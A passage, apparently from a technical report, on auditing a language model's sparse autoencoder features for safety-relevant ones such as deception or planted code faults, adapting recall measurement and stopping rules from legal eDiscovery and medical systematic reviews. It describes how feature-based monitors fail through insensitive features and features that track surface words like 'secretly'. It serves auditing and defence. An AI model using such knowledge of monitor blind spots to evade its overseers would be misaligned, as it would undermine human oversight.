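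EleutherAI also asked a model to write texts that fit an explanation, then checked whether the texts activated the feature. For a significant fraction of explanations, they did not. This test can't distinguish a wrong explanation from a feature that fails to respond to text it should cover.

### Features that stay silent on matching text

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated the two possibilities by not using labels. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating texts and asked it for ten new, similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

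They applied this to a Gemma 2 dictionary of about a million features. Of the 1,347 tested features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. A reviewer would have had no reason to doubt the labels of these 82 features, yet the features missed at least half the texts they appeared to cover.

The problem might have been the new texts, so the researchers mixed 62 that had failed to activate a feature with real activating texts and texts for unrelated features. Human judges, who did not know which was which, rated 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the real activating texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples.

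Sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in those with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Feature absorption may partly explain this. Tian and colleagues also excluded features that activated too rarely or depended on longer passages, which left only about one in five features in the largest dictionary. Nobody knows how sensitive the rare features are, and a feature for an unusual danger would probably be among them.

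Low sensitivity can hide a feature from the ranking as well as weaken a monitor built on it. A feature that activates on 20% of matching texts would fail Safe-SAIL's second threshold even if every text in the category matched it. Weng and colleagues found three features in their own database that responded to the addresses of pornographic websites but barely activated on onlyfans.com, even though the model confidently classed it as an adult site.

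### Features that track surface words

A feature can also respond to the right texts for the wrong reason. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into the ordinary text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this made 45% to 90% of the features more active, counting weak effects. In the 14 combinations that the paper reports in most detail, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect.

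Inserting words did not explain the remaining features, so the researchers gave 248 of them to Gemini 3 Pro. For each feature, the model guessed the pattern, wrote texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and rephrased real reasoning to remove the pattern. The model found counterexamples for every feature, and the researchers concluded that none was a genuine reasoning feature. Many of the features responded to openings such as "Let's break down".

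The sparsity penalty may explain why. Ma and colleagues consider a simplified case in which reasoning adds a fixed cue to the activations in one direction, plus variation spread over many others. If the directions are at right angles and the penalty is λ per unit of activation, the best value for each component h of the activations is:

z = h − λ/2 if h is above λ/2, and 0 if h is between −λ/2 and λ/2

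If λ/2 is 0.3, a cue of size 1 keeps a value of 0.7. Variation of the same total size spread over 100 directions is only about 0.1 in each, so almost all of it disappears. The autoencoder would then learn a feature for the word "wait" but none for the reasoning that follows it.

The score of zero out of 248 came from a strict test. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, and a useful but imperfect feature could easily fail. The model may also represent reasoning through many features together. Still, a safety team that compares deceptive transcripts with honest ones, as several audits have done, could end up with features for words like "secretly". Before labelling such a feature "deception", the team could easily test it by inserting those words into harmless text.

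### Measured recall in medicine and law

Feature studies measure how well a label fits a feature, but not what share of the safety-relevant features a labeller recognises. Medical and legal researchers can measure the equivalent share of relevant abstracts and documents because experts have already labelled them.

*Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews* (2025) tested four models on five clinical questions. Overall recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, was 94% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 88% for Llama 3.3 70B and 85% for GPT-4o. These estimates were very uncertain, and the 95% interval for GPT-4o ran from 67% to 94%.

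Later models did better on one review. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* (Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on screening 790 references about stem cell treatment after heart attacks, 93 of them relevant. With 100 references per prompt, recall was 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 99% for GPT-5 mini, 97% for GPT-5 and 95% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But with 400 references per prompt, GPT-5 mini found only 48% of the relevant ones. A team that saves money by labelling hundreds of features in one prompt should check recall at that batch size.

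The perfect score has two caveats. Two human reviewers rechecked every reference that either of the two strongest models classified differently from the original label in all ten of its runs, and they changed five references from relevant to irrelevant. Had those five kept their original labels, a model that found only the other 93 relevant references would have scored 95%. The published review may also have been in the models' training data.

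Other models and prompts gave worse results. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (2026) tested 515 prompts with Llama and Mistral models on four reviews published after the models' training data ended. Recall averaged 83.6%, but the models accepted nearly two thirds of the irrelevant papers. The prompts with the best balance of recall and precision found only 72.2% of the relevant papers.

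False alarms would be a greater problem with features than with references, because relevant features are much rarer. In the stem cell review, 11.8% of references were relevant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly accepted about 5% of the others. If only 100 of a million features were relevant, a labeller with the same error rate would flag about 50,000 irrelevant ones. People could not read them all, so the labeller's output would still need ranking.

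Legal review is often closer to the judgement a safety reviewer has to make. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave LLP tested a generative AI tool on about 45,000 documents from the opioid industry. To count as responsive (relevant to the request), a document had to contain evidence about compliance with the law; mentioning opioids or sales was not enough. An expert independently labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive. The AI tool had found 87.7% of these (95% interval 77.9% to 94.2%), while a conventional review had found 64.4%.

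Cormack and Grossman (2026) argue in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* that these two figures are not comparable. The conventional review used an older machine-learning tool to select documents, then counted only those that a team of contract lawyers also marked responsive. The AI review counted every document its tool selected. The lawyers, who read the request differently from the expert, rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive. With the lawyers' decisions applied to both tools, recall was 64% for the older tool and 59.5% for the AI tool. Without those decisions, recall was 97.2% and 88%, respectively, although the older tool had selected about three quarters of the collection to reach its figure.

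### Combining the error rates

A feature has to survive several stages before a person inspects it. Suppose a dictionary contains 1,000 relevant features. The labeller recognises 900 of them, and the ranking places 90% of those, or 810, high enough for people to read. Recall is then:

0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

The multiplication is exact only if the second 90% is the ranking's success rate on features that the labeller recognised. If the team measured that rate on all relevant features, multiplying assumes that the two stages make their mistakes independently. Recall is 90% if both stages miss the same 100 features and 80% if they miss different ones. The range is much wider at lower rates. Two stages at 60% give a product of 36%, but true recall could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

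It is hard to assume that the two stages miss features independently. A silent feature might get a poor label and also rank low, so both stages would miss it. But a labeller may do best on narrow features with an obvious vocabulary, while a ranking by average activation favours features active on many tokens. Each stage would then miss features that the other had handled well, and overall recall would be lower than the product of the two stages' recalls.

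The opioid documents allow a rough check on multiplying the recall of the two stages. The AI tool selected 87.7% of the responsive documents, and the lawyers accepted 66% of all responsive documents. If their mistakes were independent, about 58% would have passed both stages. Cormack and Grossman report 59.5%, so multiplying worked well there. These figures also show that a careful labeller's recall can fall substantially once people review its selections. In the dictionary example, reviewers who recognised 90% of the relevant features they read would lower recall from 81% to 73%.

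A second labeller could recover some of the relevant features that the first one misses. Fagerberg and colleagues suggest combining models so that each one's errors matter less. If two labellers each recognised 90% of the relevant features and erred independently, passing on everything that either one flagged would raise the first stage's recall to 99%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because models trained on similar text and shown the same misleading excerpts would tend to miss many of the same features. Combining them would also pass more false alarms to the ranking stage. A team could measure the gain by running both labellers on features that people have already labelled, a set it would need anyway to allow for labelling errors in a recall guarantee.

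## Legal document review: learning from reviewers' labels and deciding when to stop

A legal experiment suggests that people are poor judges of their own recall. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) studied two lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit. An IBM search system held the full text of about 40,000 documents, roughly 350,000 pages. The lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into keyword searches. The lawyers judged the results and could ask for as many new searches as they liked. Work on a request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied, which meant believing that the searches had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

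Blair and Maron then estimated the true figure for 40 of the requests. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so sampling the whole collection would have taken too long. They drew random samples from the parts of the unretrieved material that seemed most likely to contain relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they differed from ordinary search results. Average recall was 20%, ranging from 2.8% to 78.7% for individual requests. These figures are upper limits, because any relevant documents outside the sampled parts would lower them.

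The lawyers' mistake is understandable because, on average, 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, and they never saw the relevant documents their searches missed. The searches missed documents because people describe the same thing in different words. One request concerned an accident, which the people involved preferred to call an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". Another concerned "trap correction", which other documents called the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" or the "air truck". Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours tracing these alternative names and stopped only because they ran out of time. A safety team that searches feature labels for "deception" can likewise miss relevant features whose labels use other words.

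### Continuous active learning

Each relevant document that Blair and Maron found gave them new words to search for. Continuous active learning (CAL) automates this process. It is a form of technology-assisted review (TAR), in which a trained model chooses or ranks the documents that people read. CAL works as follows:

1. Reviewers find a few relevant documents, usually with a keyword search, and label them along with some irrelevant ones. These are the seed.
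2. The system trains a classifier on all the labels so far.
3. The classifier scores every unlabelled document and ranks them by score.
4. Reviewers read and label the batch at the top of the ranking.
5. The system adds the new labels and returns to step 2, until someone decides to stop.

A common choice of classifier is logistic regression, which estimates the probability p that a document is relevant:

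p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Here x is a list of numbers describing the document, such as how often each word occurs. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. If reviewers mark several documents about the "wire warp" as relevant, the weights on those words rise, and other documents containing them move up the ranking.

Versions of CAL differ in how often they retrain the model. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called AutoTAR, which makes each batch 10% larger than the last. Another system, ASReview, retrains after every document. AutoTAR also draws random unlabelled documents and treats them as irrelevant during training, which does little harm when nearly all of them are irrelevant.

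*Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) compared CAL with two other methods. One trained its classifier on randomly chosen documents, and the other on the documents about which the classifier was least certain. In both, training eventually ended, and reviewers then worked down a final ranking. The comparison covered eight tasks, four from a public research competition and four from real legal matters. The collections held between about 294,000 and 1.1 million documents, of which 0.25% to 3.92% were relevant. A simulated reviewer supplied stored labels in batches of 1,000.

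CAL reached 75% recall after 4,000 to 18,000 documents, or 0.8% to 4.4% of the collection. Training on random documents took 7,000 to 99,000, even though Cormack and Grossman used hindsight to choose the best point to end training. With the same hindsight, training on uncertain documents matched CAL on two tasks and took up to 2,000 more documents on the others. Real reviewers can't choose that point in hindsight, and when training on uncertain documents ended after 2,000 documents, one task took 237,000 documents, compared with 6,000 for CAL.

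Cormack and Grossman were not neutral judges, since they developed CAL and advocate its use, but they published their test software so that others could repeat the comparison. The 75% target is a more important limitation. CAL's progress slowed noticeably at about 70% recall and nearly levelled off above 80%, so the results are less informative about the effort needed to find the last relevant documents.

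The seed mattered a lot when relevant documents were rare. In one task, only 0.25% of documents were relevant, and a random seed of 1,000 documents contained just two of them. CAL then needed 637,000 documents to reach 75% recall, compared with 6,000 when the seed came from a keyword search. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a later version of CAL that can start from a short query, a description of the topic or a single relevant document.

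### What CAL would need for features

OpenAI's team and Vetter and colleagues each ranked features before anyone had judged the features' relevance, and did not revise the rankings afterwards. CAL would revise its ranking after every batch. Its classifier would need a description x of each feature, which could come from at least three sources.

The written explanation is the simplest to use, because methods built for documents would work on it unchanged, but the labeller's mistakes would carry over to the classifier. The texts that activate the feature contain more information, especially if they include weaker activations, but they take more computing to process. The feature's direction is already a list of numbers and doesn't depend on anyone's description. If the dictionary has split a relevant feature into several, the direction of one could help find the others, as long as they point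 in similar directions. It would help less with features that have related meanings but unrelated directions. A classifier could use all three kinds of information, and a team could test which combination ranks planted features highest.

The label is harder to define. If relevance depends on topic, a reviewer can read the activating texts and answer yes or no within minutes. Labeling a feature by what it causes requires steering the model with it. At the speed of Vetter and colleagues' runs on the smaller models, a batch of 1,000 features would take one GPU four to nine weeks. It would be faster to train the classifier on topic labels and steer only with the features that reviewers mark relevant, but that ranking would still miss features with a harmless topic and a harmful effect.

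Training labels don't have to be perfect. On one of the 2014 tasks, only 31% of the documents that the simulated reviewer marked relevant were truly relevant, and CAL still reached 75% recall after 11,000 documents. Disagreement between reviewers affects the measurement of recall more than it affects training. In *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2018) draw on earlier research to suggest that if two competent reviewers each pick 100 documents as relevant, they will probably agree on only about 67. Measured against the second reviewer's picks, the first reviewer's recall would then be about 67%, even if neither was careless.

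Relevant features are so rare that a random seed set would probably contain none. A team would have to start with known features, such as those that respond to prompts about deception, or with a written description of what it wants to find.

### Rules of thumb for stopping

CAL does not specify when to stop, and Cormack and Grossman left that question to later research. The simplest option is a fixed budget, for instance 50 batches or half the collection. The team knows the amount of work in advance, but the budget doesn't depend on how many relevant items remain. In one variant, reviewers stop after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for each relevant one they find. The figure 2,399 comes from the sample size needed to estimate elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin would be too wide to be useful for a feature dictionary in which 0.01% of the features are relevant.

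Another option is to stop after a run of irrelevant items, often 50 or 200. If a share x of recent items was relevant, reviewers will have to read about 1/x items to find the next relevant one, and at some point that is too much work. According to Bron and colleagues, this rule often leaves recall low or saves little work, and it frequently misses the common target of 95% recall. Grossman and Cormack recommend a related rule, stopping when irrelevant labels outnumber relevant ones by more than 1,000.

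Both rules would work badly in the invented dictionary, where reviewers found ten of the 100 relevant features in their first 1,000. The 1,000 rule would stop the review after about 20 more irrelevant features, with recall still at 10%. A run of 200 irrelevant features would be no more informative, because 90 relevant features would remain among a million. Such a run would occur 98% of the time if the ranking had become no better than chance, and 84% of the time if the next features were ten times as likely as average to be relevant.

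The knee method examines the whole discovery curve, which plots the number of relevant items found against the number reviewed. The curve usually climbs steeply and then bends. In 2016 Cormack and Grossman, in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review*, proposed stopping when the slope after the bend is much lower than the slope before it:

ρ = (Rᵢ ÷ i) ÷ ((Rₛ − Rᵢ + 1) ÷ (s − i))

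Here s is the number of items reviewed so far, and i is the position of the bend, the point on the curve farthest from a straight line between its two ends. Rₛ and Rᵢ are the numbers of relevant items among the first s and the first i items reviewed. The review stops once s is at least 1,000 and ρ reaches a threshold. That threshold is 156 minus Rₛ if reviewers have found fewer than 150 relevant items, and 6 otherwise. It is higher when they have found few relevant items, which guards against stopping on too little evidence.

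Suppose reviewers find 300 relevant items in the first 1,000 and 40 in the next 1,000. The slopes are 0.3 and 0.041, so ρ is 7.3 and the review stops. If the second 1,000 had contained 50, ρ would have been 5.9 and the review would have continued.

Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, tested several rules on a fifth of a collection of 804,414 news articles. They simulated 450 reviews, ten for each of 45 categories, each starting from a different seed document. The table shows how far recall typically was from the target when a rule stopped, in percentage points (root mean squared error). It also shows the average amount of reading as a multiple of the minimum possible. If a review stopped too early, this amount includes the further reading needed to reach the target.

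| Rule | Error, 70% target | Cost, 70% target | Error, 90% target | Cost, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee | 18 | 2.4 | 17 | 2.4 |
| 2,399 plus 1.2 per relevant item | 26 | 3.8 | 30 | 3.4 |
| A batch of 200 with 20 or fewer relevant | 50 | 13.7 | 63 | 10.3 |
| The same, with three more rounds of patience | 35 | 5.2 | 42 | 3.6 |

The knee method did best of these four, but a typical error of 17 or 18 points is too large to support a promise about recall. It was also designed for a target of 70%, and its formula has no setting for adjusting the target to 95%.

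### When relevant items form unlike groups

All the stopping rules based on how quickly relevant items are found depend on the assumption that a slowdown means few are left. A slowdown can also occur when reviewers have exhausted one kind of relevant item and the classifier has not yet encountered another.

Suppose a dictionary has 300 relevant features for lying in conversation and 100 for hidden faults in code, and the two groups' explanations share few words. The seed comes from conversations. CAL finds 290 features in the first 2,000, all about lying, and only five more in the next 1,000. The ratio ρ is then about 24, so the knee method stops the review. The 1,000 rule would have stopped it earlier, and a run of 200 irrelevant features would almost certainly have occurred as well. Recall is 74%, but reviewers have found none of the 100 features for hidden faults in code.

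Cormack and Grossman gave a similar example in 2014 to criticise random training. If a collection is mostly emails, a random training set might include none of the relevant spreadsheets, and the classifier could learn that spreadsheets are irrelevant. They found it hard to imagine such a blind spot lasting through a CAL review, because the classifier selects less obvious documents once the easy ones are gone. *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) supported this with simulations in which CAL reached high recall on each aspect of a topic as well as overall.

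This is good evidence that CAL can get from one group to another if the review continues, but a stopping rule may end the review during the flat stretch between them. Features may also differ more than aspects of a single legal topic do. A team can reduce the risk by including examples of every group it can name in the seed. For groups nobody has thought of, it needs a sample that doesn't depend on the classifier.

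### Checking a sample too often

A random sample of the unreviewed pool seems to solve the problem, because every remaining item has the same chance of selection. Many legal teams therefore review documents until a rule of thumb suggests stopping, then label such a sample. If they find nothing relevant in it, they stop. Otherwise they add the sample to the training data, resume the review and try again later with a new sample.

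*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) explains that this procedure is biased because each test is another chance for a lucky sample to end the review. If a test wrongly passes an inadequate review 5% of the time, a team that takes ten independent tests while recall is still too low has a 40% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The team would still report 95% confidence, because its last test was designed to give that level.

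The recall estimate is still biased if the team keeps a single sample and checks it after every batch. Suppose a team labels a random sample in advance, finds ten relevant items in it, and plans to stop when the review has reached eight of them. Estimated recall is then 80%. But ten random points divide the full sequence of relevant items into 11 stretches of equal average length, so the eighth point lies on average 8/11 of the way along. True recall therefore averages only 73% and falls short of 80% about two times in three. The estimate is too high because the team stops right after reaching a sampled item, which raises the estimate.

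### A certified stopping rule

Lewis and colleagues solve this by choosing in advance how many sampled items the review must reach before it can stop, which makes stopping too early unlikely. They call this the quantile binomial confidence bound rule.

A review that continued to the end would reach every relevant item in some order, and stopping after the first 80% of them would give a recall of 80%. If the target recall is t and a random sample that the ranking does not use contains r relevant items, each of those r items has a probability t of being in the first fraction t of all relevant items reached, however good or bad the ranking is. The number of sampled items in that fraction therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in r tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability t.

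The review stops when it reaches the j-th sampled item. This is too early only if at least j of the r items lie in the first share t:

chance of stopping too early = sum, for k from j to r, of C(r, k) × tᵏ × (1 − t)^(r − k)

C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from r. For 95% confidence, the team picks the smallest j that keeps this chance at or below 5%. The formula is slightly cautious when the collection has few relevant items.

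The calculation is simplest when the review must reach every sampled item, so that j equals r. Only the last term of the sum remains, and the chance of stopping too early is tʳ:

- For 80% recall, 0.8¹³ is about 0.055, which is too high, and 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.044. The sample needs 14 relevant items.
- For 95% recall, 0.95⁵⁸ is about 0.051, which is just too high, and 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049. The sample needs 59 relevant items.

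A team can check its progress as often as it likes under this rule, because checking doesn't change the position of the sampled item that the guarantee concerns. The team chose that item by number before it knew where any of the sampled items would fall.

Cormack and Grossman had already proposed a special case in 2016. Their target method draws random documents until it has found ten relevant ones, hides those ten from the classifier, and stops when the review has found all ten again. They proved that this gives at least 70% recall with 95% reliability. Lewis and colleagues point out that nine would be enough, since 0.7⁹ is about 0.040, and that ten give at least 74% recall with the same reliability.

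The guarantee depends on correct labels in the sample. If reviewers must reach all 59 items before stopping and one is an irrelevant feature labelled relevant by mistake, the ranking may put it near the end, and they could read almost the whole dictionary. Labelling a dangerous feature irrelevant is worse for safety, because if the person labelling the sample consistently fails to recognise one kind of dangerous feature, the guarantee doesn't cover that kind.

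A review with a guarantee of 80% recall can also miss an entire group that makes up less than 20% of the relevant items. In the example with 300 lying features and 100 code features, a review could reach 70% recall without finding any code features, and 80% recall would require finding at least 20 of them. To guarantee 80% recall for every group, a team needs separate samples from the groups, each with at least 14 relevant items.

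Medical researchers have adapted a hypergeometric test to decide when to stop reviewing, and some courts have required parties to label a new sample after the review has ended.

### The cost of overshooting

Requiring the review to reach every sampled item keeps the sample small but usually makes the review much longer than necessary. On average, the review reaches the last of 14 randomly sampled relevant items after finding 14/15 of all the relevant items, so a team that wanted 80% recall would stop at 93%. For the 95% target and 59 items, the average is 98%. Those extra points take a lot of reviewing because relevant items become sparser as the review goes on.

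A larger sample allows the review to leave some sampled items unreached. These are the requirements for 80% recall at 95% confidence, with the average recall at the stopping point, j ÷ (r + 1):

| Relevant items in the sample | Items the review must reach | Average recall at the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% |
| 22 | 21 | 91% |
| 30 | 28 | 90% |
| 129 | 111 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

The sizes between these rows can be worse choices. With 21 relevant items, for example, the review still has to reach all of them, and average recall at the stop rises to 95%. The team then needs both a larger sample and a longer review.

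Lewis and colleagues counted the articles each review required reading, including the sample, for nine categories of the same news collection, with 100 random samples of each size. For most categories, larger samples greatly shortened the longest reviews. In one category of medium frequency and difficulty, the longest review with 14 relevant articles in the sample required reading 14 times as many articles as the longest with 30. In another, where about 3% of the articles were relevant, the longest review with 14 required reading almost the whole collection. For that category, the longest review was shortest when the sample had 129 relevant articles.

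The news category for Algeria was an exception, in that the smallest sample required the least reviewing overall. Only 0.24% of the articles were relevant, so reviewers had to read about 410 irrelevant articles for each relevant one in the sample. The ranking also placed every relevant article within the first 6,400 documents, so stopping too late could not add much work.

Safety-relevant features are probably rarer than articles about Algeria, which favours a small sample. But nobody has shown that a feature ranking reaches the last relevant item so quickly, and a few features with misleading explanations could make the end of the review very long. A team could estimate this extra work beforehand by checking the positions of the lowest-ranked planted features.

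Lawyers have another reason to avoid overshooting, because a company that must hand over 80% of the relevant documents may not want its opponent to see 90%. A safety team would want to find more dangerous features, so its only reason to avoid overshooting would be the time spent on irrelevant ones.

### Stopping without a random sample

The cost of sampling has led researchers to look for estimates that need no extra labels. Yang and colleagues proposed adding up the classifier's own probabilities:

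estimated recall = sum of p over reviewed items ÷ sum of p over all items

In their tests, a cautious version of the rule, which stops only when the lower end of a confidence interval reaches the target, had a typical error of 21 points at the 70% target and 14 at the 90% target. The estimate is right only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. For example, about 10% of the items with a probability of 0.1 must be relevant. On difficult categories, the classifier gave relevant items low probabilities, so the simple version of the rule stopped too early. An unfamiliar group of features would probably cause the same error, because the classifier would give its members low probabilities and almost none of them would be counted as missing.

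Bron and colleagues use several models in parallel and compare which relevant documents each one finds. Their method relies on Chao's estimator, which comes from research on population sizes. In its simplest form, it estimates the number of relevant documents not yet found as f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂), where f₁ is the number found by exactly one model and f₂ the number found by exactly two. If one model found 40 documents and two models found 20, an estimated 40 would remain. The method performed well on several datasets, but documents that all the models tend to miss add little to either count, so the estimate can be too low.

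*A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (Bin-Hezam and Stevenson, 2025) introduces GRLStop, a model trained to make the stopping decision itself. It divides a ranking into 100 equal batches and describes the state of the review with 102 numbers. One hundred of them give the share of relevant documents in each batch, measured for batches already read and estimated by a classifier for the rest. The other two are the number of batches read and the target recall. A small neural network uses these numbers to choose whether to stop or continue. It learns from completed reviews in which the right stopping point is known, and its total reward is highest when it stops exactly there.

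Bin-Hezam and Stevenson tested GRLStop on six collections of medical abstracts, emails and news articles. With a recall target of 90%, average recall was 84% to 95%, and reviewers had to read only 1% to 7% of the documents. Few other methods came as close to the ideal stopping point. But the share of topics that reached the target was 70% to 77% in the three medical collections, 64% in the news collection and 94% in one email collection. The other email collection had only two topics, and one of them reached the target.

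These results show why a good average doesn't guarantee recall. GRLStop provides no bound on the chance that the next review will fall short, and a lawyer who used it on one case could not tell whether that case was among the failures. Changing the reward to favour recall made the method reach the target more often, but it required more reading and still provided no bound.

GRLStop would also be hard to train for features, because it needs many completed reviews in which every relevant item is known. Models with planted behaviours could supply some of these reviews if researchers had identified all the features involved, but the network might learn a stopping rule that suits planted features and stops too early on natural ones. GRLStop also divides the items into only 100 batches, which is too coarse for a dictionary of a million features. Each batch would contain 10,000 features, and reviewers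 would have to read that many before they could stop.

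## Medical systematic reviews: a hypergeometric test for stopping

Legal teams often aim to find 70% or 80% of the relevant documents, while medical reviewers usually aim for 95% of the eligible studies because missing studies can make a pooled result less reliable. Journals are less likely to publish studies that found no benefit (publication bias), and a review that also misses those that were published will tend to make a treatment look better than it is. Each missed study also takes patients out of the analysis, which makes a small effect harder to detect. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (2024) gives these as reasons why guidelines ask reviewers to miss as few studies as possible. The guidelines also ask for a selection process that another team could reproduce.

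The 95% figure is a convention, and reading every record doesn't guarantee it. *The SAFE procedure* (Boetje and van de Schoot, 2024) cites research in which human screeners missed about 10% of the relevant records.

### Testing whether recall is below target

Medical reviewers can read records in an order set by a model that retrains on their labels, as lawyers do with continuous active learning, and they must also decide when to stop. The certified rule for legal review needs a random sample that already contains enough relevant items. In *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) instead propose sampling only the records that remain unread late in the ranked review. Reviewers stop following the ranking, draw unread records at random and label them. They then calculate the probability of finding so few relevant records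 if recall were still below target.

Suppose they have found 95 eligible studies, 2,000 records remain and the target is 95%. If five eligible studies remain, the total is 100 and recall is exactly 95%, which meets the target. If six remain, recall is 95 ÷ 101, or 94.1%, which does not. The null hypothesis, the claim that the sample has to disprove, is therefore that at least six eligible studies remain. In general, the smallest number of missed studies that would put recall below target is:

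K = (found so far ÷ target) − found before sampling + 1, rounded down

"Found so far" includes any eligible studies in the sample. With none in the sample yet, K = 95 ÷ 0.95 − 95 + 1 = 6.

The hypergeometric distribution describes draws in which nobody puts an item back. If N records remain and K of them are eligible, the chance that a random sample of n contains exactly k eligible ones is:

P(k) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) ÷ C(N, n)

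C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The test adds up this chance for every number of hits from zero to the number observed. Reviewers can stop if the sum is below 5%. They don't need to repeat the calculation for seven or more missed studies, because so few hits would then be even less likely.

The chance that a sample of n records contains none of the six eligible studies is roughly (1 − n ÷ 2,000)⁶, since each of the six has to lie outside the sample. This chance is 5.002% after 785 records and falls below 5% at the 786th, when the reviewers will have read 39% of the remaining records. If they find one eligible study along the way, they will have found 96, K will rise to 7, and they will need to read about 1,040 records in total without finding a second.

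The required sample depends mainly on how many misses the target allows. With 950 studies found and 20,000 records left, K is 51, and about 1,140 records without a hit are enough, or 6% of the remainder. When there are few relevant items, reviewers must check a larger share. One computer science review in Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's tests had 47 relevant papers among 5,999. After the ranking had found 45 of them, 5,029 records remained and K was 3, so reviewers would have needed almost 3,200 records without a hit to confirm that they had already met the target. A safety team that had found 95 relevant features and had a million left would have to read about 393,000 without finding another.

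The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every eligible study in the sample. If they recognised only 90%, the chance of finding none of the six in 786 records would be about 7%, so the test would be wrong more often than its stated 5%.

Repeated testing could also raise the error rate, as it does in legal review when a team keeps sampling until it passes. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen recalculate the probability as the sample grows. They make no formal correction for this, but they simulated a million samples in each of six scenarios. Whenever sampling began with recall below target, the share of trials that stopped too early was within 0.2 percentage points of 5%. A cautious team could avoid the problem by fixing its sample size in advance and testing once.

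### Treating the ranked tail as a random sample

Random sampling makes reviewers read records ranked as unlikely to be relevant. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen therefore also tried a version in which reviewers screen in ranked order throughout. It treats the most recently screened records as if they were a random sample of everything that was unread when that stretch began. The software calculates the probability for every possible starting point and keeps the lowest. Reviewers stop when that falls below 5%. In the random-sampling version, reviewers use the same calculation, with a looser threshold of about 50%, to decide when to switch from ranked order to random sampling.

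The test is designed for a random sample, which ranked records are not, but this usually makes it conservative. If the ranking works at all, the next records in the list are at least as likely to be relevant as later ones. A long run of irrelevant records at the top of the remaining list is then stronger evidence that few relevant records remain than an equally long run in a random sample would be. The test doesn't account for this, so reviewers tend to screen more records than necessary.

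The error can end the review too early if the ranking puts some relevant items below average. Suppose the dictionary in the earlier example has 20,000 features, of which 300 are relevant to lying and 100 to hidden faults in code. The reviewers have read 3,000 and found 295 relevant features, all about lying. If the classifier puts the other 105 relevant features at the bottom of the list, K is 16, and the test ends the review after about 2,900 more features without a hit. Recall is then 74%, but the reviewers believe with 95% confidence that it is at least 95%. A random sample of 2,900 unread features would contain about 18 relevant ones, so the review would continue.

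Buscar, software from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, extends the test to a biased urn, a model in which some items are more likely to be drawn than others. This could reduce unnecessary reading if reviewers knew how much better than chance their ranking was. So far the institute has validated only the setting with no bias, which is the original test.

### Recall achieved and work saved

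Callaghan and Müller-Hansen simulated 100 reviews on each of 21 labelled collections from medicine and computer science, with 284 to 8,911 records. Both versions of the test used a 95% recall target and 95% confidence. The random-sampling version missed the target in 3.29% of runs and saved an average of 15% of the reading, while the ranked version missed it in 0.95% and saved 17%. The error rates were low partly because reviewers had sometimes passed the target before the test began, so in those runs it could not stop them too early.

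Savings of 15% to 17% are modest, and simpler rules saved more. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row saved 41% on average but missed the target in 39% of runs. Another common method estimates the number of relevant records from a random sample at the start, then stops when reviewers have found 95% of that number. This method missed the target in about 40% of runs, and its most common saving was zero.

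Errors in the initial estimate cause problems in either direction. In a collection of 20,000 records with 500 relevant, a random sample of 1,000 gives an estimate so low that reviewers miss the target 48% of the time. Another 29% of the time, the estimate is so high that reviewers never reach 95% of it and read the whole collection. They reach the target and save work in only the remaining 23% of cases.

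### Combining rules of thumb

Boetje and van de Schoot consider statistical methods hard for non-specialists to use. Their SAFE procedure combines several simple checks, which they revised after a meeting with 26 experts. Reviewers first label a random sample, for example 1% of the records, and use it to make a rough estimate of how many are relevant. They then follow the ranking until all four of these conditions hold:

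1. They have found every key paper, meaning the important studies that experts named in advance.
2. They have screened at least twice the estimated number of relevant records.
3. They have screened at least 10% of the collection.
4. The last 50 records or so were all irrelevant.

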